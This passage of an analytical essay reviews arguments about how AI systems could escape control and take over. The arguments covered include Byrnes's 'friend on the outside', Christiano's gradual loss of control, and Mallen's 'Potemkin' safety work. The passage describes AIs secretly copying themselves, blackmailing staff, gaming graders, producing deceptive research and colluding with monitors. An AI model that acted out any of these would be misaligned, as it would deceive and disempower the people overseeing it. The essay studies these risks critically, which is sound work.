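The step from evading a monitor to seizing power depends on what Byrnes calls a "friend on the outside". An AI that secretly copied itself onto the internet would have an ally that could gather money and computing power and help with almost anything a reward function might measure. The ally could run extra experiments for an AI that wanted to write a great scientific paper, or blackmail the laboratory's staff for one that wanted reward. In a footnote, Byrnes says he isn't assuming that the AI plays the training game. He says it might really want to write a good paper, though he expects it would want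 to impress the graders.

Byrnes's argument is the best attempt of the three to explain, without reward-seeking, why punishment might fail to remove a bad disposition. It supports the other premises less well, at least for today's systems. Byrnes mainly has in mind a future kind of AI that learns and plans as the human brain does. He extends the argument to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he said in 2025 was not yet the case. He thinks the older method of training on human ratings mostly produces harmless nonsense when pushed too hard, such as the word "bean" over and over. He worries more about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, since models trained that way already lie and cheat.

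Shah's strongest objection was that developers reward an AI for what it did over a limited period, which is short at present, so training favours secret power-seeking only if it increases the AI's reward within that period. Byrnes doesn't accept that training limits how far ahead the kind of AI he has in mind will plan, and he gives the example of his ten-year-old, who is following a thirty-year career plan. Another commenter expected the period to grow to a year or even ten years, as companies train AIs on longer and longer jobs. Shah thought that even so, Byrnes should conclude that secret power-seeking might happen, not that such reward functions were "doomed", as he had written.

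Byrnes also doesn't address whether the AI would ever get its opportunity. He said that training so far had confined models to a closed environment during each episode, which limited the damage. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test rather than training, but it shows that such confinement can fail.

### Losing control without a takeover plan

Cotra and Byrnes both describe a system that plans towards something. In 2019, Paul Christiano described a failure that comes much closer to needing only selection. In the first part of his two-part essay on what failure looks like, no AI has a plan to take over.

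Christiano starts from the difference between aims that are easy and hard to measure. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many kinds of persuasion and keep what works. If you want to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would create the kind of society he wants, trial and error won't tell you whether you've succeeded. Machine learning greatly improves the pursuit of measurable aims, so Christiano expects our ability to achieve them to increasingly exceed our ability to achieve aims that are hard to measure. People will use measures as substitutes for what they care about, and strong optimization will make the two diverge. For instance, companies might use profit to measure how well they serve customers, until pursuing it mostly means manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

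People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to fix by reasoning about it, so people also leave the fixing to trial and error against some measure. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going, and there may never be a moment when everyone recognises this.

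This is the selection claim applied to an economy, with profits, ratings and polls taking the place of graders. It avoids several of the added premises. The stakes are high because people have put AI systems in charge of important things. No system has to carry out a long plan, since each only has to be good at its own job. Gaining control doesn't have to serve anyone's goal, because people hand it over voluntarily.

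The case for catastrophe then depends almost entirely on why people couldn't correct the problem once they saw it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons. If AI is the only efficient way to get things done, people who want to stop delegating to it have no good alternative, and coordinating to give it up would be very hard. People may also be unsure how things are going.

Critics weren't persuaded that these reasons are enough. One pointed out that YouTube's recommendation system first maximized clicks, and that the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. On this view, dependence on AI explains why we would keep using it, but not why we couldn't improve it. The critic examined five proposed explanations of how the problem could become permanent, and argued that each either didn't lead to catastrophe from misaligned AI or assumed, without saying so, that the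 AI sought power.

Christiano largely agreed. He said the catastrophic versions of his first scenario involve a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which is "the main way the problem is locked in". Without it, he thought, chasing the wrong measures might stop us from using AI to improve things like government, but he didn't consider that an existential risk in itself. So by Christiano's own account, the scenario that requires the fewest assumptions about AI motives doesn't lead to existential catastrophe unless power-seeking is added.

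The second part of his essay supplies that premise by describing systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence, and it would resist attempts to remove it. Christiano worried mostly that influence-seeking would emerge from selection during training, rather than from an AI reasoning that influence would help with an assigned goal. Another commenter suggested an economic version, in which companies keep choosing AIs that deceive people in ways that gain power, because those AIs will tend to make more money, whether or not they intend to. Both accounts require an AI that behaves as though it wanted power, but not one that wants reward. Nobody has measured how strongly markets would select for such behavior.

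Shah thought such accidental disasters were much less likely than ones in which an AI works out that it should deceive people, and guessed the odds at about 20 to 1. An AI that never considers how people will react would ask them for help with its undesirable plans, and they would stop it. The economic commenter thought an AI could learn to mislead people by habit, as people often mislead others by first fooling themselves. That is plausible for flattery and overly optimistic reports, but harder to believe of a takeover that people are trying to prevent.

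Mallen describes a near-term version of Christiano's problem that need not itself become permanent. He calls it *Potemkin work*, after the villages with impressive fronts and nothing behind them. Companies plan to have AIs do much of the research on making later AIs safe. Much of this research is hard to check, while research on making AI more capable is fairly easy to check, because you can run the experiment and see whether performance improves. Agents that only try to do well where someone might look could therefore speed up the building of powerful systems while filling the safety work with convincing mistakes.

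Mallen presents this as a danger of fitness-seeking, but he notes that AIs might do sloppy work on hard-to-check tasks simply because training gave them little useful feedback on those tasks, an explanation that requires no motive. Of all the routes from faulty grading to catastrophe, this one assumes the least about the system that learned to game its graders. But it leads to catastrophe only if a later, more capable system is dangerous for some other reason and the bad research has left people unprepared for it.

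### Habits and simple precautions

Mallen thinks a habit bundle is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. A takeover would have no precedent in training, so a bundle could manage it only if its habits happened to fit each new step. If there were twenty unfamiliar steps and an 80% chance of a suitable habit at each, the bundle would complete all of them about 1% of the time. By contrast, an agent with a goal can notice that a step has failed and try another way.

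This is a good objection to any version of the argument that infers an AI coup directly from gaming tests. It has less force against Christiano's scenario or Potemkin work, where each system only has to keep doing familiar things badly. It may also stop applying to real systems, since developers train models to plan and to recover from errors on long tasks. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face doesn't look like the work of unconnected habits. A system that starts as a bundle of habits may not stay one, if Mallen is right that long-term goals could spread among copies in use.

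Another reply is that developers could take precautions. It came up in a dispute over whether Cotra's argument relies on the confusion about reward that Turner had been criticising. One commenter defended her, saying that the argument would be unaffected if "reward" were replaced throughout with whatever led to reinforcement. But the commenter also doubted that the argument survives basic countermeasures, provided that people would recognise the AI's dangerous actions as bad if they saw them. Developers could collect examples of bad actions, label them, and train another copy of the model to watch for them. If AIs learn to pursue whatever did well in training, the monitor should keep reporting bad actions, because that is what did well in its own training. The monitored AI might try to trick it with a specially designed input, but the monitor has no particular reason to cooperate.

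This reply is stronger against reward-seekers and test-gamers than against schemers. A scheming monitor might let another schemer through because both want AIs to escape control. Mallen says a reward-seeking monitor has no straightforward incentive to cover for the system it watches, since it cares only about its own reward. So the weaker the argument's assumptions about motives, the better ordinary precautions should work. Cotra agrees that countermeasures could help. She considered only the most obvious ones, and her list of more promising ideas includes having different models check each other.

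The condition about recognising bad actions may not always hold. Cotra imagines Alex discovering a security flaw that it can see only because it knows things about computer hardware that no person knows. Alex could be fairly sure that the opportunity wasn't a trap, and people who don't know the flaw exists can't label examples of its use. The commenter attributed about half of the risk from misaligned AI to scheming and half to problems like those in Christiano's first scenario. With good monitoring, the commenter expected a larger share of the remaining risk to come from people not understanding what their AIs were doing, and thought that problem was relatively hard to work on in advance.
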